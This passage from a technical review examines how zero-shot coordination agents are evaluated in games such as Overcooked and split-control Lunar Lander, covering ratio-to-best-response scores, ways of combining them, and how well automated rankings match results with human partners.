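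At the other end of the scale, a score of 1 may be impossible. *ROTATE* (Wang et al.) describes a task in which two agents each grab one of two objects simultaneously and succeed only if they choose different ones. One partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second. Each partner's best response takes the other object, but a newcomer has to guess which partner it has, so it can't average more than 0.5 over the two. ZSC-Eval's partners may follow similar conventions that a newcomer can't know, because each one trained with a single teammate. BR-Prox is therefore more useful for comparing agents on the same test than for judging how close one agent is to perfection.

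### What the benchmark found

The researchers tested self-play and six methods designed for unfamiliar partners: fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy populations, TrajeDi, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), COLE and E3T. HSP trains an agent with partners that prefer certain events, COLE keeps adding partners during training, and E3T trains an agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random actions. The researchers ran every population-based method with three population sizes in nine Overcooked layouts.

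HSP had the highest BR-Prox in 13 of the 27 comparisons and maximum-entropy populations in 8. Self-play came last in 22. HSP's success is hard to interpret because it generates its training partners in nearly the same way as ZSC-Eval generates its test partners. ZSC-Eval criticises other evaluations for taking training and test partners from the same source, and this comparison has a milder form of that problem. ZSC-Eval does select its test partners differently and restrict their preferences more tightly.

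The methods scored about the same in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, and even self-play did well in both. The researchers think these kitchens require too few cooperative skills because the cooks share few resources. They introduced harder layouts, including one with a corridor wide enough for only one cook, and added recipes with different ingredients to some of the old layouts. The methods' scores differed more in the new kitchens. Larger training populations clearly helped only in the kitchens with several recipes.

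JaxAHT's developers left Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages out of their benchmark because of this result. That may be premature for Forced Coordination, where Kang and colleagues' self-play agents scored almost nothing with new partners. Wang and colleagues also found differences between methods in both layouts. Minimax Return did best in Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook can manage alone, but was the weakest of the older methods in Forced Coordination, where it needs a partner. How well a layout separates methods therefore depends on which methods and partners are tested, as well as on the floor plan.

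When the researchers split the partners into a more skilled and a less skilled half, every method tended to have a lower BR-Prox with the skilled half. This weakness would probably have been hard to see from returns alone. Suppose an agent earns 48 with a weak partner whose best response earns 60, and 120 with an expert whose best response earns 200. Its return is higher with the expert, but its ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Larger training populations also helped less with experts. The researchers suggest that current methods don't generate enough different experts to train with. The best responses used for weak partners might also be further from optimal, which would inflate the ratios for those partners.

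The last test used Google Research Football, in a scenario where three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper. The agent controls one attacker and unfamiliar partners control the others.

| Method | BR-Prox (95% interval) | Goals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.20 (0.14–0.24) | 0.09 |
| E3T | 0.66 (0.59–0.74) | 0.31 |
| COLE | 0.75 (0.69–0.84) | 0.36 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.78 (0.72–0.85) | 0.38 |
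| Maximum-entropy population | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 0.38 |
| HSP | 0.80 (0.72–0.88) | 0.40 |
| TrajeDi | 0.81 (0.75–0.89) | 0.40 |

Self-play is clearly the worst, but the intervals of the top five overlap so much that their order means little. Counting goals would have given almost the same ranking, so BR-Prox made no practical difference to the comparison here. It did make the scores easier to interpret, because the best responses themselves scored only about half a goal, which makes a rate of 0.40 goals better than it sounds.

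### When the best response is too weak

BR-Prox is reliable only if the best-response returns it divides by are close to the highest achievable. JaxAHT trained a separate best response to each test partner with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then tried every best response with every partner and used each partner's highest return as the reference. Some agents in the benchmark still scored above this reference. JaxAHT attributes this to the agents having practised with many partners and transferred what they learned, whereas a best response has to learn everything from one partner, who may be hard to learn with.

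An error of this kind can change the ranking. In the example above, agent P is ahead of Q whenever the best return with B is lower than the best return with A. Suppose the best response trained for B stopped improving at a return of 40, when a better policy could have earned 240. With the correct reference, P's mean BR-Prox would be 0.325 and Q's about 0.338, so Q would be ahead.

JaxAHT and ROTATE deal with this by raising a partner's reference return whenever an agent beats it. This keeps every ratio at or below 1, but it makes an agent's score depend on the other agents in the study. Suppose the reference is 80 and an agent earns 72, for a ratio of 0.9. If a later agent earns 96 with the same partner, the reference rises to 96 and the earlier agent's ratio drops to 0.75, even though its play hasn't changed. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same reference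 returns, so researchers should publish those returns along with the partners.

A best response that earns nothing causes a different problem, because the ratio's denominator is then zero. This happened with ZSC-Eval's partners in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict a best response's actions from recent episodes with the same partner. The paper lists the best response's return for every test partner in five layouts. In Bothway Coordination, Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages, one partner in ten has a best-response return of 0. The other two layouts have no zeros.

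The researchers left these three partners out of BR-Prox. That is reasonable if no agent could succeed with them, but the zero could also mean that the best response failed to learn. In that case, the test excludes some of its hardest partners. Pairing each of the three with every available agent would help distinguish these explanations. If any agent scores, the partner belongs in the test with a higher reference score. Otherwise, the evaluator can list the partner as unsolved.

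All the best-response returns in the list are multiples of 20, or of 10 in the layout with several recipes. Averages over many varied games would rarely all be such round numbers, so the figures may come from single games or from games that all had the same return. A single game is an unreliable reference, especially when the return is low. If a best response delivers one soup in ten games, its true average is 2 points. An agent that delivers one soup in five games would have a ratio of 2, and that one partner could dominate the mean.

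### Combining the scores

The interquartile mean that ZSC-Eval recommends ignores the lowest and highest quarters of the ratios. Suppose an agent has a ratio of 0 with three of its twelve partners and 0.9 with the other nine. Its interquartile mean is 0.9, so the three failures have no effect, but a fourth would lower it to 0.75. In the football test, an agent could have failed with 42 of the 168 combinations of partners without any effect on its score.

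The interquartile mean makes more sense for combining scores across training runs than across partners. *SACHI* (2026), which compares methods for training teams of agents, uses it on scores pooled from several tasks and random seeds because unusually lucky or catastrophic runs have little effect on it. A catastrophic run may be an accident that a developer can avoid by training again. But when an agent fails with the same partner in every run, the failure comes from the training method, and users who play like that partner will keep encountering it.

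The table shows how other summaries describe the agent that fails with three of its twelve partners.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 0.90 |
| Median | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.675 |
| Optimality gap | 0.325 |
| Lowest ratio | 0 |

*SACHI* also reports the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below 1. It counts any ratio above 1 as 1, and otherwise equals 1 minus the mean. This is useful when a best response is too weak, because an inflated ratio with one partner can't offset a failure with another.

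The mean is a better default than the interquartile mean because every failure lowers it. The lowest ratio shows a complete failure directly, but it depends on a single partner, so a mistake in that partner's reference return would change the result. With only 20 or 30 partners, an evaluator can publish every ratio. Readers can then see whether the failures involve a particular kind of partner, such as partners who never pick up dishes.

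Wang and colleagues come close to this in ROTATE. Their main score is the mean of the ratios, and they also report the interquartile mean, the median, worst-case returns and a breakdown by partner. ROTATE had the highest mean in five of six tasks, and in those five it also ranked first on the other summaries. The breakdown showed that its advantage was spread fairly evenly across partners, which matters more for robustness than a high average.

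ZSC-Eval also recommends 95% confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the training runs for each partner while keeping the partners fixed, so the intervals cover variation between training runs but not uncertainty from the choice of partners. If the agent in the table had identical scores in every run, its interval would have zero width. Treating its twelve partners as a random sample from a larger group would give an interval for the mean of roughly 0.45 to 0.90. Even that interval wouldn't describe performance with real users, because ZSC-Eval deliberately selects unusual partners and counts rare kinds as much as common ones.

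### How later studies use the procedure

Recent papers have mostly borrowed parts of ZSC-Eval instead of the complete procedure.

| Study | Test partners | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| *CooT* | 10 or 15 per task, trained to prefer certain events and chosen by BR-Div | BR-Prox and return |
| *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* | 12 per kitchen, trained and chosen in a similar way | Mean return |
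| *ROTATE* | 9 to 13 per task, some trained and some scripted | Mean ratio to the best known return |
| *JaxAHT* | Scripted, trained and based on human play | Mean ratio to the best known return |
| Teiletche and colleagues | 4 scripted partners per game | Mean return |

CooT's evaluation stays closest to the original but leaves out the half-trained partners, so it doesn't test how well an agent plays with beginners. It also changes what the score measures, because each agent plays 50 episodes in a row with the same partner and CooT can use its record of the last five. The score therefore includes what the agent learns about a partner over time, whereas strict zero-shot coordination would count only the first episode.

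CooT's results show why the ratio is useful for comparing kitchens. Its BR-Prox was 0.96 in Bothway Coordination and only 0.62 in Asymmetric Advantages, even though its average return was lower in Bothway Coordination (102 versus 129). A developer therefore has much more to gain by working on Asymmetric Advantages. In Counter Circuit, CooT's BR-Prox of 0.30 was the highest of any method compared, but it still left most of the possible reward uncollected.

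Wang, Chuang and colleagues also checked how much the choice of partners mattered. They compared the set chosen by BR-Div in Coordination Ring with two sets chosen at random. The average returns were:

| Method | Chosen by BR-Div | Random set 1 | Random set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 |
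| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 |

CooT came third with one set, second with another and first with the last, although the paper describes the relative performance as stable. Behaviour cloning did come last every time. The standard deviations over three training runs were as high as 12.9, so the test can't reliably rank the top three methods with any of the sets.

CooT's training and test partners were generated in the same way, so the researchers checked whether the two groups overlapped. They paired partners from each group with best responses to partners from the other, and returns were low. An agent that had only memorised responses to its training partners would therefore have done badly with the test partners.

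The partner-prediction study uses ZSC-Eval's method for selecting partners but not its score. The researchers chose new events for a burrito-making game, such as chopping ingredients, grilling and washing plates. They sorted nine preferences into three groups of three and trained a partner for every combination of likes and dislikes within a group, which gave 3 × 2³ = 24 candidates. Before calculating BR-Div, they divided each event count by the highest count for that event, which stops frequent events from dominating the selection. They kept half of the candidates, so the selection couldn't add much variety beyond what the hand-written preferences already contained.

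Reporting mean returns made some of their results harder to interpret. In the layout called Open, the seven methods averaged between 55 and 249 points. In Forced-Coord, they all averaged between 18 and 25, which could mean either that no agent could have earned much more with those partners or that every method coordinated badly. The researchers had already trained a best response to each partner to calculate BR-Div, so they could have reported the ratio of each method's return to the best response's with little extra computation.

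The hand-chosen events are the hardest part to carry over to a new task. ZSC-Eval acknowledges that designing them takes care and a thorough understanding of the task, and that nobody can list every relevant event. It suggests that language models could help write the reward functions. Wang, Chuang and colleagues had to change the events even between Overcooked kitchens. In Bothway Coordination, for instance, a partner on the side without a serving area can't deliver soup, so a preference about deliveries would have no effect.

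ROTATE and JaxAHT take partners from several sources to avoid relying on one list of events, but each source favours methods that resemble it. Wang and colleagues found that fictitious co-play did especially well with test partners from ordinary self-play training, which resemble its training partners. Jing and colleagues found that the two methods they tested did moderately better with held-out partners trained by reinforcement learning than with scripted ones. Evaluators should therefore report the scores for each source as well as the combined score.

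Differences in tuning can also outweigh differences between methods. JaxAHT tested up to 140 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best one with a separate group of partners, so no method was tuned on the partners in the final test. No method was best everywhere, but fictitious co-play, from 2021, was among the three strongest overall, along with CoMeDi and ROTATE. JaxAHT suggests that earlier comparisons may have underrated it because they controlled the amount of computing less strictly. Scoring against the best response can't correct for poor tuning, because a badly tuned agent gets a low ratio even if its training method is sound.

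## Checking the scores against human partners

An automated test can help a developer choose an agent to work with people only if the agents that do well in the test also do well with people. The direct way to check this is to rank the same agents by their automated scores and by their results with human partners, then compare the rankings. Few studies have done this, and most of the evidence comes from trials designed for other purposes.

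### Five methods in two kitchens

The clearest comparison is in *ZSC-Eval*. The researchers recruited 152 people through a university and kept the data from 145 of them, aged 18 to 35. In both Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, each person played one game of about a minute with each of seven agents. The order was random, and people could tell the agents apart only by hat colour.

The published comparison ranks five training methods by their results with people and with three kinds of automated partner: ZSC-Eval's test partners, models cloned from recorded human play, and ordinary self-play agents.

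| Layout | Partners | HSP | Maximum-entropy population | Fictitious co-play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Cloned models | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
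| | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| | Cloned models | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, then

$$
r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .
$$

In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first with people and third with the cloned models, while the maximum-entropy population ranked third with people and first with the clones. The other three methods kept the same ranks. The squared rank differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the rank correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.60.

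Five ranks can't establish much. Five methods can be ordered in 120 ways, and 5 of those have a correlation of at least 0.90 with any given order, so a random ranking would do that well about 4% of the time. It would reach at least 0.70 about 12% of the time. In Coordination Ring, the correlation is 0.90 in one case and 0.70 in the other only because HSP and COLE swap ranks.

Including self-play also makes the agreement look better than it is, because self-play predictably came last in all eight rankings. Without it, ZSC-Eval's correlations are 0.80 and 1.00, the cloned models' are 0.80 and 0.20, and the self-play partners' are 0.40 and −0.80. ZSC-Eval still does best, but its advantage over the cloned models comes entirely from one kitchen, since their rankings are identical in Coordination Ring.

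The human ranking is also uncertain. In a ranking, a lead of one point counts the same as a lead of several soups, so where two methods scored nearly the same with human partners, a different sample of 145 participants might have reversed their order.

The results ease one worry about ZSC-Eval, that its test partners might favour HSP because HSP trains with similar ones. In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first with both ZSC-Eval's partners and people, but third with the cloned models. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked one place higher with ZSC-Eval's partners than with people, but it also ranked one place higher with the cloned models.

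### Substitutes for people

Cloned models are the most common stand-ins for people in Overcooked, and they are often trained on very little data. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, the clone used as a test partner was trained on five recorded trials in most layouts and three in Forced Coordination. A single model trained on five recordings can't represent the variety of real players. Knott and colleagues found that even their best clones failed most tests of unusual situations.

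Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tried another way of building a human-like partner, training agents by reinforcement learning but giving them some human limitations. In their version of Lunar Lander, one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone. A constrained partner sees the game late, takes time to press a key, needs a short recovery before the next press, and misses small changes in speed and tilt. The average delay between seeing and acting is 140 to 190 milliseconds, depending on the partner.

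To test whether this made the partners play more like humans, they had 20 people each play ten games alone and compared them with constrained and unconstrained agents on 22 features of play. They measured the gap between groups by energy distance, which is twice the average distance between members of different groups, minus the average distance within each group. The constrained agents were 4.12 from the people and the unconstrained agents 7.41, while random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the constrained agents 1.62 times and the unconstrained agents 6.12 times. But the constraints made the agents less like people in how often they left both controls alone. People and unconstrained agents did so 45% of the time, and constrained agents 31%.

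Every training method in the study scored lowest with the constrained partners. Fictitious co-play agents averaged 280 points with new partners generated the same way as their training partners, and about 183 with the constrained ones. If people are more like the constrained partners, ordinary cross-play will overstate how well an agent does with people, even where it ranks the agents correctly.

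### Trials where the automated winner also won with people

In three recent trials, the method with the best automated scores also did best with people.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, from November 2026, presents CECP, a method that trains an agent with a population of partners across many generated kitchens. The researchers recruited 73 people, aged 19 to 72, through the online platform Prolific. Each person was randomly assigned to one kitchen, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and played one 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent. CECP had the highest average return in cross-play, with cloned models, and with people. The test was harder for CECP because its agents had never trained in these kitchens, while most of the others had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. The cross-play and clone averages cover five layouts,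 but people played only two of them.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent called TALENTS, which sorts partners into types and keeps updating its guess about which type it is playing with. The trial used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, expiring orders and dishes that can burn. Each of the 119 participants played one layout for four minutes with each of three agents: TALENTS, an agent trained with partners from a generative model (GAMMA), and an agent trained as a best response to a population of partners. The researchers slowed the agents to the speed of an average human player. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = 0.003).

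It had also won the automated test, with 431 points against 323 for GAMMA and 195 for the best response, averaged over four layouts. But in Forced Coordination the order was reversed, with scores of 28, 41 and 70. People played that layout too, and whether the order also reversed with them would have been a good test of the automated scores. The published tests combine the layouts, so they don't show whether it did.

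In the third trial, Kang and colleagues tested their method of training an agent with partners that have learned to avoid certain states. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, with seven kinds of agent across all five standard layouts. The new method scored highest in every layout, both with people and with cloned models.

All three winners were the researchers' own methods. Researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than the alternatives, and a method that had failed with people would have made a less attractive paper. So these trials are better evidence that the new agents are good than that automated tests can rank agents in general. The order of the agents below first place matters more for judging the tests.

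Kang and colleagues published enough data to check those places for six methods. The table compares each method's cross-play return, averaged here over the five layouts, with the average number of deliveries in its games with people.

| Training method | Cross-play return | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
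| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 108 | 2.1 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.03. Fictitious co-play came second in cross-play, but when paired with people it delivered about half as many soups as E3T did.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the average is calculated. Self-play agents earned 499 in Asymmetric Advantages, where a cook can manage alone, and between 10 and 187 in the other layouts, so that one layout dominates the average. Dividing the returns in each layout by the self-play score of ordinary self-play agents there corrects for this and raises the correlation to about 0.52. Fictitious co-play still ranks second in cross-play, and E3T still ranks fourth.

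E3T may do better with people because it trains with a partner that sometimes acts at random, and random actions are perhaps closer to a person's mistakes than a well-trained agent's habits are. The comparison is rough because the delivery counts may include only the agent's own deliveries, not the whole team's, and because a correlation of 0.52 across six methods could easily be chance. Still, it doesn't support the idea that cross-play can rank the methods below the winner.

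### What the team score leaves out

A team's score depends on both players, and a person can make up for a bad partner. Two teams might each deliver five soups, but in one team the person and the agent share the work, while in the other the person does nearly everything and has to steer around an agent that keeps blocking the corridor. Few people would choose the second agent despite the equal scores, and some would stop using it.

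Kang and colleagues therefore counted collisions, in which one cook blocked the other's attempt to move. After each game, they also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they had coordinated with the agent. The new method had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest ratings. In a recording from Counter Circuit, for example, when a person tried to pass an ingredient across the counter, the self-play agent bumped into them and carried on alone, while the new agent took the ingredient and completed the delivery.

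However, collisions per delivery depends on the score. If two agents each collided 12 times in a game, one that made 1.2 deliveries would have 10 collisions per delivery and one that made 2.9 would have about 4. Collisions per minute would show whether the better-scoring agent got in the way less.

People's ratings mostly agree with the scores when one agent is clearly better. In the ZSC-Eval trial, participants' rankings were broadly consistent with the scores. Participants in the CECP trial rated the winning agent as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The agreement was weaker in the TALENTS trial, where the TALENTS agent outscored both alternatives but was rated significantly higher on fluency and trust than only one of them, the best response to a population.

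McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, examined whether people prefer some agents for reasons other than score. In their first experiment, 59 people compared a self-play agent with an agent trained to pursue varying goals. The second agent scored higher in four of the five standard Overcooked layouts, and most people preferred it in the same four.

In the second experiment, all 116 participants played with the same policy under three conditions. In one, they could tell it to favour or avoid delivering dishes and loading onions. In another, they saw settings they couldn't change, and in the third they saw no settings. After each game they rated the partner on a 21-point scale.

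At a given score, people rated the partner whose settings they controlled 1.55 points more effective and 1.39 points more enjoyable than the partner with hidden settings. These differences were slightly larger than the 1.25 and 1.23 points associated with one extra delivered dish. When people could see the settings but not change them, they found the partner more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. People also gave lower ratings to partners that seemed to ignore their settings, and ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment dropped more when people had chosen the settings themselves.

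McDonald and Gonzalez also suggest that people gave up points for predictability. In three layouts, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. This is less convincing because there were nine combinations of settings and people had only three practice games in each layout, so many may not have known which combination scored best.

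In an earlier study, published in 2021, Siu and colleagues evaluated people playing Hanabi with learned and rule-based agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that rule-based agents had by then fallen slightly behind learned ones in performance, but people who played with the rule-based agents still regarded them as better teammates. One likely reason is that designers build rule-based agents around conventions that people already use, so a person can work out what a hint means.

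People may not prefer the partners they score best with, so it would help to predict their preferences without a trial. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) collected publicly available Hanabi agents, had every pair play together, and calculated a range of measures for each agent before testing some of the agents with people. Such studies also need a reliable way to ask people about their partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed two rating scales for this with data from 409 people. In its Hanabi study, 94 people played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. None of the Overcooked trials above included human pairs, so they can't show how far the best agents are from an ordinary human partner.

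### The limits of human trials

People are the partners that matter, but a trial gives each of them very little time with an agent.

| Trial | People | Kinds of agent each person met | Play with each in one kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval* | 145 | 7 | about 1 minute |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | 7 | 1 minute |
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | 73 | 6 | 200 steps |
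| Li and colleagues | 119 | 3 | 4 minutes |
| McDonald and Gonzalez, first experiment | 59 | 2 | 1.5 minutes |

Rare failures are unlikely to show up in such a trial. Kang and colleagues' participants played 200 games with each method, which gives only an 18% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 games. The CECP trial, with 73 people, would very probably include someone with a habit found in one person in twenty. But each person played only one short game, so the evaluator could easily mistake a failure caused by that habit for a beginner's bad luck.

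The trials also measure training methods more than individual agents. In the CECP trial, each game used an agent drawn at random from eight separately trained ones. This keeps one lucky training run from deciding the result, but it means that each agent averaged fewer than five games per kitchen. A developer who planned to release one of the eight would learn very little about that agent from the trial.

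The sample analyzed can be smaller than the number of people recruited, because researchers have to exclude people who stop playing or don't read the questions. Li and colleagues collected data from 119 participants and excluded those who were inactive or failed a check question. If they used a standard analysis for their design, the published test statistics correspond to 86 people for the scores and 64 for the ratings of fluency and trust. The smaller sample for the ratings may be one reason they separated the agents less clearly than the scores did.

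People's skill varies widely, which can hide real differences between agents. Having every participant play with every agent helps, because an evaluator can then compare each person's results across agents. The CECP trial had this design, but the researchers tested the differences in return as if a separate group of people had played with each agent, which loses much of the advantage. They did use a paired test for the ratings.

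The participants are mostly students or paid online workers who know they are in an experiment. Many earn a bonus for a high score, so they have a reason to put up with an annoying partner that someone at home or work might switch off. No one in these trials has days or weeks to adapt to an agent.

### A planned test of cross-play

In October 2026, Simmons and colleagues published a plan to test whether cross-play rankings hold when the agents play with people. At publication, the study had ethical approval and was scheduled but had not yet taken place.

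The plan is for 100 people to play the split version of Lunar Lander. Each will play 20 games alone, 20 with each of four kinds of agent, and 20 more alone, for about 20 minutes of play in total. Afterwards they will rank the agents and say whether each one adapted to them and made the game easier than playing alone. Simmons and colleagues will train ten agents with each method, and ten people will play with each agent. They will analyse the scores with the model

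$$
y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_j + u_i + v_{j,k_i} + \varepsilon_{ij},
$$

where $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s average score with method $j$. The term $\beta_0$ is the expected score with the reference method, $\beta_j$ is the difference that method $j$ makes, $u_i$ is the person's own skill, $v_{j,k_i}$ is the quality of the particular agent they played with, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. Separating these terms should prevent a skilled participant or a lucky training run from passing for a better method.

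This design addresses several weaknesses of the earlier trials, but comparing these four methods may not test cross-play very well. Averaged over all the automated partners, population-based training scored 251.7, training with constrained partners 250.8, fictitious co-play 244.4, and joint training of the two players 227.7. The top three scores are so close that a different order with human partners would be weak evidence against cross-play. The only clear prediction is that joint training will come last.

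The 40 individual agents could provide a better test. Simmons and colleagues could compare each agent's cross-play score to its average score with its ten human partners, both across the four methods and within each one. A strong relationship within a method would especially help a developer who has trained ten agents with that method and must choose one to release.
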